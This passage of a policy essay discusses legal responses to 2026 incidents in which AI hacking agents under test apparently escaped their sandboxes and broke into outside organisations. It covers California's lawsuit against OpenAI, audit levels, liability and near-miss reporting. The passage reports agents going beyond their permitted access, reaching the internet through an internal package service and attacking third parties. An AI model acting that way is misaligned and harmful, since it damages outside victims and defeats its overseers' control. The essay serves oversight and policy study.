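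State attorneys general have gone further, and a coalition of them wrote to OpenAI in August. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a statement from the Pennsylvania Attorney General, describes OpenAI as having "released" the model responsible, when OpenAI was running an internal test. The error matters because many legal duties begin at release.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued the company on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given that OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. His office also complained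 that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about other incidents.

According to his office, Bonta's case relies on older law rather than SB 53. He alleges a public nuisance and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, which applies to every kind of business. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and use secure test environments. If he wins, OpenAI would be legally required to isolate its tests, which none of the AI laws in the table requires.

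Bonta also seeks $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. CBS News quotes him as saying the attack was one of 80 known incidents. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions.

80 incidents × $2,500 = $200,000

17,000 actions × $2,500 = $42.5 million

Even the larger sum is less than the estimated cost of a week's delay. The court order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the money.

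OpenAI told CBS News that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. It has a point, since agents from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into other organisations. But the allegations against OpenAI include missed warnings and the restart on 7 July, and the other companies' published accounts describe nothing comparable. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

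No authority is known to have fined a developer for an isolation failure in 2026. This is weak evidence about whether penalties would work, because hardly any authority has had time to impose one. The inquiries have probably cost developers legal fees and taken up managers' time, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have changed how any sandbox is built.

### Making isolation compulsory

The case for a legal standard is that outsiders bear most of the harm and can't protect themselves by choosing another product. A minimum rule could require only that, before a hacking test with safeguards off, someone who didn't build the environment try to reach the internet from inside it and record the result. This check would have taken Irregular's customers a few minutes and should have prevented most of the break-ins.

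OpenAI's sandbox would still have passed this check in July. A law based on good practice as of June 2026 would probably have permitted an internal package service like OpenAI's, and developers could have cited it as proof that they had done enough.

Rules that specify equipment become outdated. A better law would set the goal, require an attack exercise and a safety case for the most dangerous tests, and let an agency update the details. The agency would need staff who understand sandboxes well enough to reject a bad safety case, and such people are scarce and expensive to hire.

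Small firms object instead to the fixed cost of an attack exercise. Exempting companies by revenue, as SB 53 does for its framework requirement, spares them that cost but also exempts a small company with a very capable model. SB 53 still requires some of these companies to report incidents. It counts the computing used for the original training run as well as any later modification, so a small firm that adapts another developer's huge model may qualify as a frontier developer.

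The duty would make more sense if it depended on which tests a company runs. Companies of any size would be exempt unless they run an unrestrained hacking agent, and those that do can reasonably be expected to pay for a sealed network.

### Outside audits

Of these laws, only the one in Illinois requires audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that delaying the requirement until 2028 gives the industry time to build up auditing expertise.

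The Illinois audit checks whether a developer complied with its own framework. If the framework doesn't mention outbound access, an auditor could do the job well without ever checking it. The developer also picks the auditor. Illinois bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, and SB 813 lets designated auditors charge market rates but bars fees that depend on the result. Both rules are weaker than the safeguards in the Indian pollution experiment, which assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund.

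*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a more demanding design with four assurance levels, defined by how much confidence an audit justifies. The lowest level is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The highest is continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues see the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

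The 2026 failures give some idea of what each level might achieve.

- At the first level, auditors with a few weeks and limited access would read that Irregular's tests were offline. They would find the open connection only if they asked somebody to try it.
- At the second, with deeper access to staff and internal records, they would have a fair chance of hearing about the message board that an OpenAI team saw in May.
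- At the third and fourth, auditors would watch continuously and could have questioned the decision to let a suspicious run continue in June. They still might not have known about the flaw in the package service.

These are guesses, but they suggest that the second level is worth paying for and that the first could give false reassurance if the auditors rely on documents. Yearly audits can also go out of date. OpenAI's environment changed repeatedly between May and October, so a certificate from April would have described a system that no longer existed. Auditors could make the certificate expire whenever the developer adds a connection or starts testing a much stronger model.

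Brundage now leads an institute that works on verification, so he stands to benefit if audits become more common. But after its own incidents, Anthropic offered METR roughly the second level of access, which makes it hard to argue that such access is impractical.

### Liability

Under liability, a developer chooses its own precautions and pays damages if they fail. This avoids rules that become outdated, and a small firm that never harms anyone pays nothing. The California suit will test whether existing law already works this way.

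Criminal law seems a poor substitute for testing and reporting rules, because hacking laws generally depend on intent and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended an attack on Hugging Face. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would likely violate the main American hacking statute.

Civil liability depends on victims finding out who harmed them, so a duty to notify victims would help them bring claims. A developer might also keep less detailed logs so that there is less to hand over in court. Courts could respond by treating missing logs as evidence of carelessness.

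SB 813 contains a sensible compromise on how audits affect lawsuits. If an AI model causes harm, its developer's audit under a recognised standard is relevant but does not decide the case. The developer gets some credit for being careful, and the victim can still show that the sandbox was not properly isolated.

### Protected reporting

Liability makes developers wary of admitting mistakes, which is the argument for letting them report some mistakes safely. SB 53 provides part of such a system through confidential incident reports, but it lacks the more useful part, a category for near misses such as the agents' use of the package service in May. Aviation's reporting scheme depends on reports of near misses.

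A duty to report every escape could make developers test less. SB 53 rightly excludes tests designed to elicit deception, because a developer that deliberately looks for a danger shouldn't have to treat it as an emergency each time it finds one. A near-miss rule could keep that exclusion and apply only when an agent gets past a boundary that the testers meant to hold. To keep developers from testing less, a law would also have to require the tests.

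Confidentiality can also protect a company's reputation at the expense of the people it harmed. A reasonable rule would keep near misses confidential but require developers to promptly notify any outside organisation whose systems an agent has entered.

Employees are the other source of reports. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who warn the authorities, but only if their job involves the risk of critical safety incidents and they reasonably believe there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It probably did not protect the OpenAI employees who told Reuters about the wiki, since the wiki was not a catastrophe and the law does not list news agencies among the recipients of protected reports. Other California whistleblower laws may still protect people who report a breach of the law to the government. SB 53 offers little protection to an engineer who reports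 an open connection that has not yet harmed anyone and breaks no commitment in the company's framework.
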